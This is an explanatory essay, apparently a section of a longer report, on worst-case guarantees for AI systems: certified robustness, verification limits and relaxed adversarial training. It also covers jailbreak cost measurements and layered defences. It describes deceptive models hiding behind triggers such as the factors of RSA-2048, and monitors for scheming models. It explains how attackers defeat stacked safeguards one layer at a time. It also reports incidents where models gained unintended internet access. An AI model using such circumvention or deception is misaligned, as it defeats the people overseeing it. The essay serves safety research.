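Carlini agreed with a questioner after his talk that text might be easier to defend because it gives an attacker fewer choices. An attacker may be able to adjust a million numbers in an image, while a prompt might contain a thousand words. If each pixel value can take 17 levels, as in a standard test that allows changes of up to 8 levels in either direction, choosing a whole image takes about 4 million bits. Choosing 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17,000 bits. But many models now accept very long prompts, and one of about 250,000 tokens would give the attacker as many choices as the image. Carlini worried more about checking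 whether defences work. He said he could find out in two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

The optimists and pessimists are partly measuring different things. Image researchers usually give the attacker complete access to the network and count any misclassification as a failure. Anthropic's attackers could only send messages, and they had to get detailed answers to most of a list of questions. Anthropic can also retrain its classifiers when someone reports a new attack, whereas researchers usually test image defences as fixed systems. These advantages helped Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues make attacks slower and build defences that need less computation. They haven't put an upper limit on how badly the guarded model can fail, and Carlini and the other critics are right that nobody yet knows how to measure one.

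Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid problems that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. Anthropic's narrower aim partly follows this advice, since its classifiers can succeed without blocking every harmful answer. Shlegeris was concerned with monitors that review a scheming model's actions. Such a monitor can't tolerate as many mistakes, though it may also face very few attempts. Anthropic's tests gave people hundreds of thousands of attempts, so they don't directly measure how well a monitor would do against a capable attacker that has only one or two attempts.

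## Whether worst-case guarantees are attainable

A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a system behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. It puts an upper limit on the loss, which testing can't do. Researchers can now provide such guarantees for image classifiers against very small changes to a picture. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will never do anything harmful, and people disagree about whether better methods could provide one.

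### What a certificate proves

For a classifier f and an input x, a certificate at radius ε is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within a distance ε of x.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. The true share of robust answers may be higher, because a classifier can be robust on an input even when the proof fails. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain the reverse problem in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks. For a simple linear classifier, researchers can calculate the exact distance from an input to the nearest one that gets a different answer, but that distance may be tiny.

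A certificate shows that small changes to an input won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a sloth so that the classifier labels it a race car. If the altered picture is far enough from any picture the classifier would label differently, the "race car" label can still be certified. In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users may mistake such a certificate for evidence that nobody has attacked the system. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that a certificate for limited pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotated picture.

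### Bounding a network layer by layer

Interval bound propagation produces a certificate with little computation by tracking lower and upper bounds on each number inside a network. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds b. If every input is within r of a centre c, every output is within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses this rule for a network's first layer, and the same arithmetic works for later ones. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the method applies it to both ends of each interval.

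Take a toy network with one input x and two hidden values, h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(x). Its score is h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and it answers "cat" if the score is positive. For a picture with x = 1, the method gives these ranges:

| | x can change by 0.1 | x can change by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| h₂ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Calculated range of the score | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
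| True range of the score | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the calculated score stays above zero, which proves that the answer is always "cat". For changes of up to 0.2, the answer is still always "cat", but the method can't prove it because it allows h₁ to be at its lowest value while h₂ is at its highest, and no single x produces both.

These overestimates grow from layer to layer, so developers train networks to keep the calculated ranges narrow. Training with more precise bounds has given worse results. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to the cruder bounds being smoother, which makes them easier to train on. The best recent methods combine crude bounds with adversarial training and then use a slower, more precise program to check the finished network.

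Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show how much difference this training makes. They started with a seven-layer network that had been through adversarial training alone. It classified 88.7% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly, and 72.4% withstood a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, the limit in the earlier sloth example. But the checking program couldn't certify any of the first ten pictures within its 1,000-second time limit. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first while keeping its own bounds narrow. The program certified 65.1% of the second network's answers, but ordinary accuracy fell to 79.2%. When pixel values could change by up to 8/255, ordinary accuracy fell further, from 73.6% to 53.7%.

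Another method bounds how much a network can magnify a change to its input. The largest possible magnification is called the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If the winning label's score leads the next one by M, no change smaller than

M / (L√2)

can alter the answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. A lead of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35 if L is 1 but only 0.0035 if L is 100.

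A large lead therefore doesn't prove that an answer will survive small changes to the input if L is large or unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's winning label for a CIFAR-10 picture led by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to erase the lead. With a network designed to have a small L, the answer was guaranteed to survive any change of up to about 0.24. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on L, but it is usually far above the true value. For twenty layers that could each double a change, the limit is about a million. Designers avoid this by building every layer so that its constant is at most 1.

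### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, asks the network to classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of this vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28.

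If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, the radius is

0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two possible answers. Changing the picture by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If all we know is that 90% of the original cloud gets answer A, the worst possibility is a flat boundary with the other 10% directly ahead of the moving cloud. A's share then falls to

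Φ(1.28 − d/σ),

which is 61% for d = 0.5 and reaches 50% at d = 0.64. A keeps its majority until then.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 1.2 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 1.9. At this confidence level, each certificate still has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

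More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness for smoothed models.

### How far certificates reach

The largest networks in this line of work come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, who built classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and up to two billion parameters. The table compares some of their results with those of Melis and colleagues and of Cohen and colleagues:

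| Pictures | Permitted change | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel value | Melis and colleagues, 7 layers | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | Melis and colleagues, 7 layers | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 in total | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 in total | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% |
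| ImageNet | 36/255 in total | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 in total | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 in total | Smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |

The "total" limits apply to the square root of the sum of squared changes, so they aren't directly comparable with the limits per pixel value. A total change of 1, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than one of the 256 brightness levels. Changing every value by 2/255 would produce a total change of about 3. For total changes up to that size, Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 12%.

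Smoothing did better at a radius of 1 in 2019 than LipNeXt did seven years later, but its certificates are probabilistic and it needs many runs for every answer, while LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and take a single run. Even the 81.7% for CIFAR-10 is less than one nine (90%) of certified reliability. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data adds only about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

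Two billion parameters is the size of a small language model, but these networks have a different design. Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each word influence how the network processes the others. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so it can magnify a change by any amount. Researchers have built modified versions that limit this magnification, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks. They also describe early work that certifies text classifiers against a given number of edits to the input, but an attacker who can write an entirely new prompt isn't restricted to that number.

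### Can anyone find every failure?

One objection to worst-case guarantees is that adversarial training removes only the failures that an attacker finds, and a single missed failure can be enough for a catastrophe. Christiano took this objection seriously in 2018 and gave a hypothetical example in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a thousand times more computing power would add only ten. A system used worldwide encounters far more situations than its developers can generate, so it would eventually run into failures they had missed.

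A proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in the set without checking each one. Christiano also suggested making the search easier. Developers could use interpretability tools to guide the adversary, or count the adversary as successful even if it only triggers reasoning in the model that could lead to catastrophe in another situation. They could also let the adversary change the model's internal activity directly, instead of finding an input that changes it.

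Researchers have since tried this last idea under the name latent adversarial training. Casper and colleagues reported in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) that it usually protected models better than ordinary adversarial training against attacks they hadn't trained on. The method still offers no guarantee, because the adversary may miss a harmful alteration just as it may miss a harmful input.

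### Proofs that take too long

A ReLU either passes a number on or replaces it with zero. Once we know which ReLUs in a network pass their number on, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of passing and zeroing, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs rule out large groups of combinations at once, though De Palma notes that their worst-case running time still grows exponentially with network size.

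Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that could always quickly find one or show that none exists could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem intractable. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no method can verify every ReLU network in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. P versus NP remained open as of early December 2026.

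NP-completeness alone doesn't show that verification takes exponential time. Computer scientists often derived exponential lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any exponential lower bound for verification that assumed the hypothesis no longer has that support.

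The refutation doesn't make verification practical. Translating a network into a 3-SAT problem can make the problem much larger, which may cancel out the gain from a faster algorithm. Subexponential running times can also be enormous. For example, a method that takes 2^√n steps needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps when n = 1,000,000.

The best reply to the complexity objection is that developers can choose a network that is easy to verify instead of having to verify every possible one. LipNeXt shows that this works, since its certificates take no longer to compute than its answers. The main drawback of networks built this way is lower accuracy rather than longer computing time.

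Christiano hoped to reduce that burden by verifying an easy property that the model satisfies with room to spare. In the toy network, the crude method succeeds for changes of 0.1 because the true score stays well above zero, but fails for changes of 0.2 because the score's margin above zero is too small for such loose bounds. Robustness of image labels is not an easy property, because the classifier has to tell apart pictures of different things that can be quite similar. Avoiding deliberate sabotage might be easier, since most ways of doing a job don't involve sabotage.

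A commenter under Christiano's post doubted that verification would be feasible with the available compute. A proof might need orders of magnitude more checks than training does, and the ratio would get worse as the environment became more complex. Christiano replied that this needn't happen if the property is easy and the task is hard. A property might be easy if a random network already has it, or if any given network has a close neighbour that does. If the task uses nearly all of the network's capacity, verification might add little to the total compute. The commenter agreed that compute was therefore not a clear obstacle. Neither had a realistic example of such a property, and eight years later the certified image classifiers still don't provide one.

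### What should the proof be about?

A worst-case guarantee requires a precise statement of what to prove, which even unlimited computing power wouldn't provide. For image classifiers, researchers use a simple substitute for good behaviour, which is that small changes to an image shouldn't alter its label. No such substitute is available for "harmful", because the right response to a request, such as one about hacking, can depend on who is asking. A formal specification would have to settle such cases in advance, including those nobody has thought of.

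Christiano thought this looked more like an unfixable problem than complexity did. He offered three partial answers:

- **Use a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification.** The proof would show that a fast model never does anything the slow one would call catastrophic. Developers would still need to know that the slow model was right.
- **Build up trust in stages.** A small trusted model, working as many cooperating copies, could provide the specification for a larger one, which could then help specify the next. Christiano acknowledged that the first model would remain a problem, but hoped that worst-case guarantees would be easier for a weak model answering a narrow range of questions.
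- **Do without a written specification.** Developers would start with a program that recognises catastrophes and give an imaginary adversary more freedom than any real one has. If the imaginary adversary can't cause a catastrophe, no real adversary can.

Interval bound propagation already allows for an imaginary adversary that can set h₁ and h₂ separately in the toy network, which no real input could do. Checking this adversary takes a few lines of arithmetic instead of an enormous list of real inputs. But for a language model, the program that recognises catastrophes would have to classify internal states that no real input can produce. Christiano noted that the resulting proof would have a subtle statistical meaning, unlike the plain meaning of an ordinary certificate.

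The same commenter thought the problem of specification was enough by itself to rule out verification. A slow overseer could serve as the specification in theory, the commenter thought, but this would take a lot of resources because most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification. Christiano thought a slower specification would only increase the resources needed somewhat. That answers the objection about resources, but someone would still have to extend the overseer's judgment to every possible input. Christiano didn't think any of his three answers was satisfactory alone.

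### Theorems about unavoidable failures

Some mathematicians have tried to show that certain failures are unavoidable. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues considered inputs on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, with a radius of 1. They took any class of objects to which the classifier assigns at most half of the surface. Let V be the highest density of that class, relative to an even spread over the whole surface. They proved that a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an input that gets a different label, with a probability of at least

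1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so n = 3,072. With ε = 0.1 and a perfectly even spread (V = 1), this probability is more than 99.9999% for any classifier. This is because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a region that covers half the sphere or less is close to the region's edge.

But real pictures aren't spread evenly over the sphere. A class that occupies only a ten-millionth of it has a V of at least 10 million, and photographs of cats occupy far less than that. Once V exceeds about 7.5 million, the formula gives a negative number and the theorem proves nothing. The theorem therefore shows that robustness depends on how concentrated the data are, without ruling out robust image classifiers.

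*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a language model gives some probability. The paper treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, with a small initial weight α on the bad one. Each sentence of a prompt shifts the weight towards whichever component was more likely to produce it. If the two components stay distinguishable, an attacker can keep adding sentences that favour the bad one until it dominates.

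Suppose α is one in a billion and each sentence of the attack is ten times more likely under the bad component than under the other. After nine sentences the two components have equal weight, and after eleven the bad one has 99%. In this model, each tenfold reduction in α adds one sentence to the attack, so training that made α a thousand times smaller would add only three.

It is uncertain whether real models satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Any model can be written mathematically as a mixture, but its bad component may not stay distinguishable from the rest sentence after sentence, and a model could learn to respond more cautiously to a long run of hostile text. The theorem also doesn't apply to behaviour with a probability of exactly zero, such as outputs that a separate filter always blocks. It is still a good reason to doubt that training which only makes bad behaviour rarer could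 ever provide a worst-case guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that a tester who knows only the probabilities of the top two answers under noise cannot certify a radius larger than R, because some classifier with those probabilities changes its answer just beyond R. A particular classifier may still be robust beyond R, and someone who knew more about the network's internal workings might be able to prove it.

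### Asking only for what is possible

Christiano didn't expect anyone to rule out every failure, and wanted guarantees only against malign ones. This narrower aim fits the idea of an easy property, because a random network isn't competent enough to pursue any goal and so has no malign failures.

In a later discussion of worst-case reasoning, a machine-learning researcher objected that worst-case assumptions usually make learning impossible. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible worlds, so every method does badly in some of them. Christiano replied that good predictions are impossible in the worst case, but that low regret is still a sensible aim.

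Regret is the number of extra mistakes a learner makes compared with the best of a fixed set of rules. With N rules and T predictions, a standard method keeps the expected regret below

√(T × ln N / 2),

even against an adversary. For 16 rules and 10,000 yes-or-no predictions, that is about 118 mistakes. An adversary can choose the outcomes by tossing a coin, which makes any learner wrong about 5,000 times. But then none of the 16 rules does much better, so the learner's regret stays low.

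Low regret wouldn't by itself prevent a catastrophe, because one of those 118 extra mistakes might be fatal. Christiano argued that some goals are achievable in every possible world, and he hoped that a robot not deliberately killing its owner was one of them. A robot that does nothing meets this goal in every world, which is some reason to think he was right. Meeting it while also doing useful work is harder, and he said it remained to be seen whether this was feasible.

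### Describing a failure without constructing it

Some failures depend on inputs that a tester can't construct. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses an example in which a deceptive model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the failure in testing. If somebody later published the factors, the model would start to misbehave in use.

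Relaxed adversarial training, an idea of Christiano's that Hubinger developed, lets the adversary describe such an input without producing it. Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is easy to write. Training then has three steps:

1. An adversary proposes a description α.
2. An overseer estimates how likely α is to be true of some input in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it is. Since the overseer can't run the model on the input, it has to inspect the model's internal workings.
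3. Training penalises the model by the largest value of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α) that the adversary can find.

If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.009, even though ordinary tests would have shown no failures.

Not all bad behavior is unacceptable. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. Hubinger, following Christiano, looks for a standard that makes the task only slightly harder but is strong enough that a model is satisfactory if it always meets the standard and also does well on average. One candidate is corrigibility, which means helping people stay in control. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* suggests that corrigibility may be particularly easy to verify because it doesn't seem to depend on the subject the system is working on.

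The penalty can be too low even if every estimate is right. Suppose a model has 1,000 triggers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. The total risk is about one in a thousand, but a description that covers a single trigger gives a penalty of only one in a million. The adversary would need to find a description that covers all 1,000.

Hubinger also worried that the overseer might be deceptive. In the proposal, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, meaning many copies working together with human help, so if the model is deceptive, its copies may be too. He suggested having older, trusted versions check newer ones. If they found bad behaviour, researchers could search back through the saved versions for the point where it began and restart training from just before it. This works only if a new version can't learn to fool the old ones between checks.

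A model might also misbehave at random. Hubinger's calculation for this case resembles the one by Littlewood and Strigini described earlier. It puts the risk of an unacceptable action in the next ten million at about 1% after a billion acceptable ones in training, if training and use are statistically identical. A deceptive model would look for any difference between them, and even the date might be enough to tell them apart.

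The overseer's inspection is the weakest part of the proposal. The commenter under Christiano's post argued similarly that transparency in general adds safety but can't guarantee that people will see every possible failure in a form they understand. Christiano also worried that if developers repeatedly train away the bad thoughts their tools detect, they may end up with a model whose remaining bad thoughts are undetectable. He advised treating a detected potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously reworking the project.

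### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious programme of this kind seeks proofs about an AI system's effects on the world, not just its outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out completely.

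For a system that controls a power grid, the world model might describe how current responds when a line is switched off. The specification might require that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier might then prove that the chance of an overload is below one in a million per year.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs of this kind apply to a model of the world, not the world itself. Engineers have good models of power lines, but nobody has a model that can predict the effect of an arbitrary DNA sequence on a human body. Even with a perfect model, the verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world.

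Supporters can reply that the world model may include uncertainty, and that people can restrict AI systems to areas that can be modeled well. But uncertainty about the world model itself limits the guarantee. If there is a 1% chance that the grid's model leaves out something important, and nobody knows what would happen in that case, the total risk could be as high as about 1%, even if the proof puts it at one in a million. In the Anthropic incidents of 2026, a proof that assumed the AI models had no internet access would have been valid but useless, because the assumption was false.

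Computer-checked proofs have become much easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A month later Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents did the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

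These results weaken the old objection that formal verification takes too much expert labour, but they don't show that AI can prove useful things about large neural networks. Mathematicians had already agreed on what the two theorems state, whereas nobody has agreed on how to state "this model is harmless". A true statement about a network with a trillion parameters may also have no proof short enough to write down.

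Proofs that are easy to produce should help most with the ordinary software around a model, where the specification is often simple. "No data leaves this machine" is much easier to define than "this agent does no harm". An attempt to prove the first could have exposed the configuration error behind the Anthropic incidents, if it had covered the configuration in use.

Certification programs themselves need to be verified. According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues formally verified one such program and found exploitable errors in an earlier one. In one demonstration, the earlier program certified that a model's answers on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits would withstand attacks within a given distance, but such attacks succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%. Part of the wider problem is that a common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from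 below, so a program that stops the calculation early underestimates the constant and certifies too large a distance.

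## Targets short of a guarantee

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never cause a catastrophe, so researchers who care about the worst case need a target they can approach by degrees. There are four main candidates:

| Target | What it measures | Who can measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More nines | How rarely a stated failure happens | Anyone who can run enough realistic trials | The extra nines may come from harmless failures |
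| Lower conditional value at risk | Average loss over the worst share of cases | Developers with a loss for every case | A disaster that is missing from the data has no effect |
| Higher cost of attack | Hours or money needed to break a defence | Outside testers with ordinary access | A cheaper attack may exist, or an easier model to attack |
| A limit on severity | The most damage one failure can do | Whoever controls the system's permissions | Many small failures can add up, and the limit may not hold |

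### What another nine is worth

As described earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for more nines of reliability on the grounds that each one makes civilization's expected lifetime ten times longer if catastrophe strikes at a constant rate. If that rate is λ per year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/λ years, and the chance of surviving T years is e^(−λT).

| Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of getting through a century |
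|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 36.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90.5% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99.0% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99.9% |

Extra nines don't have diminishing returns if we measure them by the average wait before a failure. But the first extra nine raises the chance of getting through the century by 54 percentage points, the second by 8.5 and the third by 0.9, so someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today faces steeply diminishing returns.

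The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, partly because AI isn't the only threat. Suppose AI contributes 0.9% a year and everything else 0.1%. Each extra nine of AI safety cuts AI's contribution tenfold, so the average wait rises from 100 years to 526, then 917, then 991, but never exceeds 1,000. The rate from AI can also rise. If people use AI ten times as much and the risk per task stays the same, the growth cancels out one nine.

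Most of the danger may instead fall within a few decades. In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave puts existential risk from AI at roughly 10% over that period. He thinks careful engineering could cut it to about 1% without a research breakthrough, which would add one nine of reliability. If little risk remained afterwards, that nine would raise civilization's expected lifetime by about 10%, and the next would add less than 1%. Each nine still cuts the probability of permanent failure tenfold, however the risk is spread over time, but the tenfold gain in expected lifetime depends on a constant rate of risk.

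Measuring these nines is even harder. Researchers can't count permanent failures, because they couldn't continue counting after the first one. They have to count smaller failures and hope that the large ones become rarer at the same time. But a chatbot could gain a nine by making fewer arithmetic mistakes without becoming any less likely to help someone build a weapon.

### Training on the worst cases

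Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all cases. To lower conditional value at risk, a developer can train on the worst share of cases instead. Rockafellar and Uryasev's work on the measure provides a convenient formula:

CVaR(β) = the smallest value, over all thresholds a, of a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / (1 − β).

Only cases with a loss above *a* contribute to the second term. For ten cases with losses of 1 to 10 and β = 0.8, the threshold *a* = 8 gives 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5, which is the average of the two worst losses. In training, the developer finds the threshold, updates the model on the cases above it, and repeats. To improve the worst 1%, the model learns from only ten cases in a batch of 1,000, so training is slow and noisy.

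Limiting the average loss over the worst 1% of cases also protects small groups of cases that nobody has labelled. If that limit is $50, no group that makes up at least 1% of cases can have an average loss above $50. A developer who knows the groups can train directly on whichever one currently has the highest average loss.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested this second method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In one task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most of the waterbirds in its training pictures appeared against water. A network that relies on the background does well on average but badly on waterbirds shown against land. Training on the worst group didn't help much by itself, because a large network can fit every training picture. No group then has any loss left to reduce, and the failures appear only on new pictures. Also limiting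 how closely the network could fit its training data raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

That is a large gain, but it is still far below the reliability that high-stakes settings need. Even a rise from 50% to 90% takes a group only from 0.3 nines to one. The method also depends on accurate labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a good model's highest losses will mostly be on those examples, and training on the worst 1% will teach it the wrong answers.

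For very rare disasters, conditional value at risk is less of an improvement on the mean loss than it seems. In the earlier example, Model B's one $10 million failure in a million tasks added $10 per task to its mean loss and $1,000 to its average loss over the worst 1% of tasks. But its ordinary $10 failures also fall within the worst 1%, so they count a hundred times more too, and the disaster's weight relative to them doesn't change. If the disaster never appears in the training data, neither measure creates an incentive for the model to avoid it.

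### The price of a jailbreak

The *AI Security Leaderboard* measures the cost of an attack in dollars. FAR.AI combined known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one in this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

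These prices are for an attacker with little skill. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 (6.3%) were universal against Grok, compared with 385 (77%) of another 500 that experts put together. If every attempt costs the same, that cuts the price from $58 to about $5, plus the expert's time. For Gemini, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 46%. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which can be more powerful.

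An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If the four models were equally useful, an attacker could pick the one that costs least to break, at $58, and making the best-defended one ten times harder to break wouldn't change that. Better defences on the strongest model matter most when it can do something dangerous that the others can't. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even easier targets. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break one.

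The effort an attack takes also depends on what the attacker needs. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests in which US government auditors got detailed plans for physical attacks from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, each in less than 12 hours. The auditors needed only one usable plan from each, so they didn't need a method that worked on 75% of requests. A company that measures only universal attacks could miss this kind of failure.

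Outsiders can measure cost of attack without seeing inside the model, which is a large practical advantage. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* criticizes the fact that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. A published cost of attack gives customers and governments a figure to compare.

Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes leaves out what the attacker gains from it. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that covers both effort and gain. Two of its four scores rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many tasks it works on. The other two rate how easily someone could find it and turn it into a working attack. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example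 is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been dangerous then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would get 0.

### What three layers are worth

Developers usually try to make attacks harder by adding layers of defence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining model training, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the layers fail independently, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates.

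Suppose three layers each stop 90% of attempts. Together they let through

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%, so an attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average. But if the attacker can test each layer separately, it takes about ten tries to find a way past each one, or 30 in total. The attacker then combines the three tricks into one attack.

| Layers | Average tries against all layers at once | Average tries against one layer at a time |
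|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40 |

*STACK* (2025) presents an attack that works this way, developing a jailbreak against each component in turn. Thirty tries is the attacker's best case, since a trick that fools one layer may alert another. Even so, a company should avoid showing users which layer blocked them, because that information lets an attacker work on one layer at a time, so the tries needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying.

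Shared weaknesses have a similar effect. Suppose each layer still misses 10% of attempts, but 1% of attempts exploit a weakness common to all three. The layers together then let through about 1.07% of attempts, and the attacker needs about 93 tries instead of 1,000. A fourth layer with the same weakness raises the number of tries only to about 99. It would be better to spend the money on finding the shared weakness, or on a layer that works differently. Gleave raised this concern about probes, which are monitors that read a model's internal signals using little compute. Defences that rely on the same signals are likely to fail together.

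### Limiting the damage

A company can also make failures less serious without making them rarer. Suppose the company operating model B caps each of the model's payments at $1,000. The $10 million failure now costs $1,000, and the total cost over a million tasks falls from $10.01 million to $11,000, compared with $100,000 for model A. The company doesn't have to find the input that causes the failure or estimate how likely it is.

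Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend several design principles from other industries that work this way. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, and no single agent should be able to carry out a dangerous action alone. Loose connections between components slow a chain of failures, which gives people time to respond.

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total, though. Ten thousand payments of $1,000 also add up to $10 million, and copies of a model that share a weakness might make them all in one afternoon, so the operator also needs a limit on total spending. Limits also have to hold in practice. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the lack of internet access was supposed to contain the models, but a configuration error gave them access. Some harms have no natural limit, because a company can't control what someone does with a dangerous answer.

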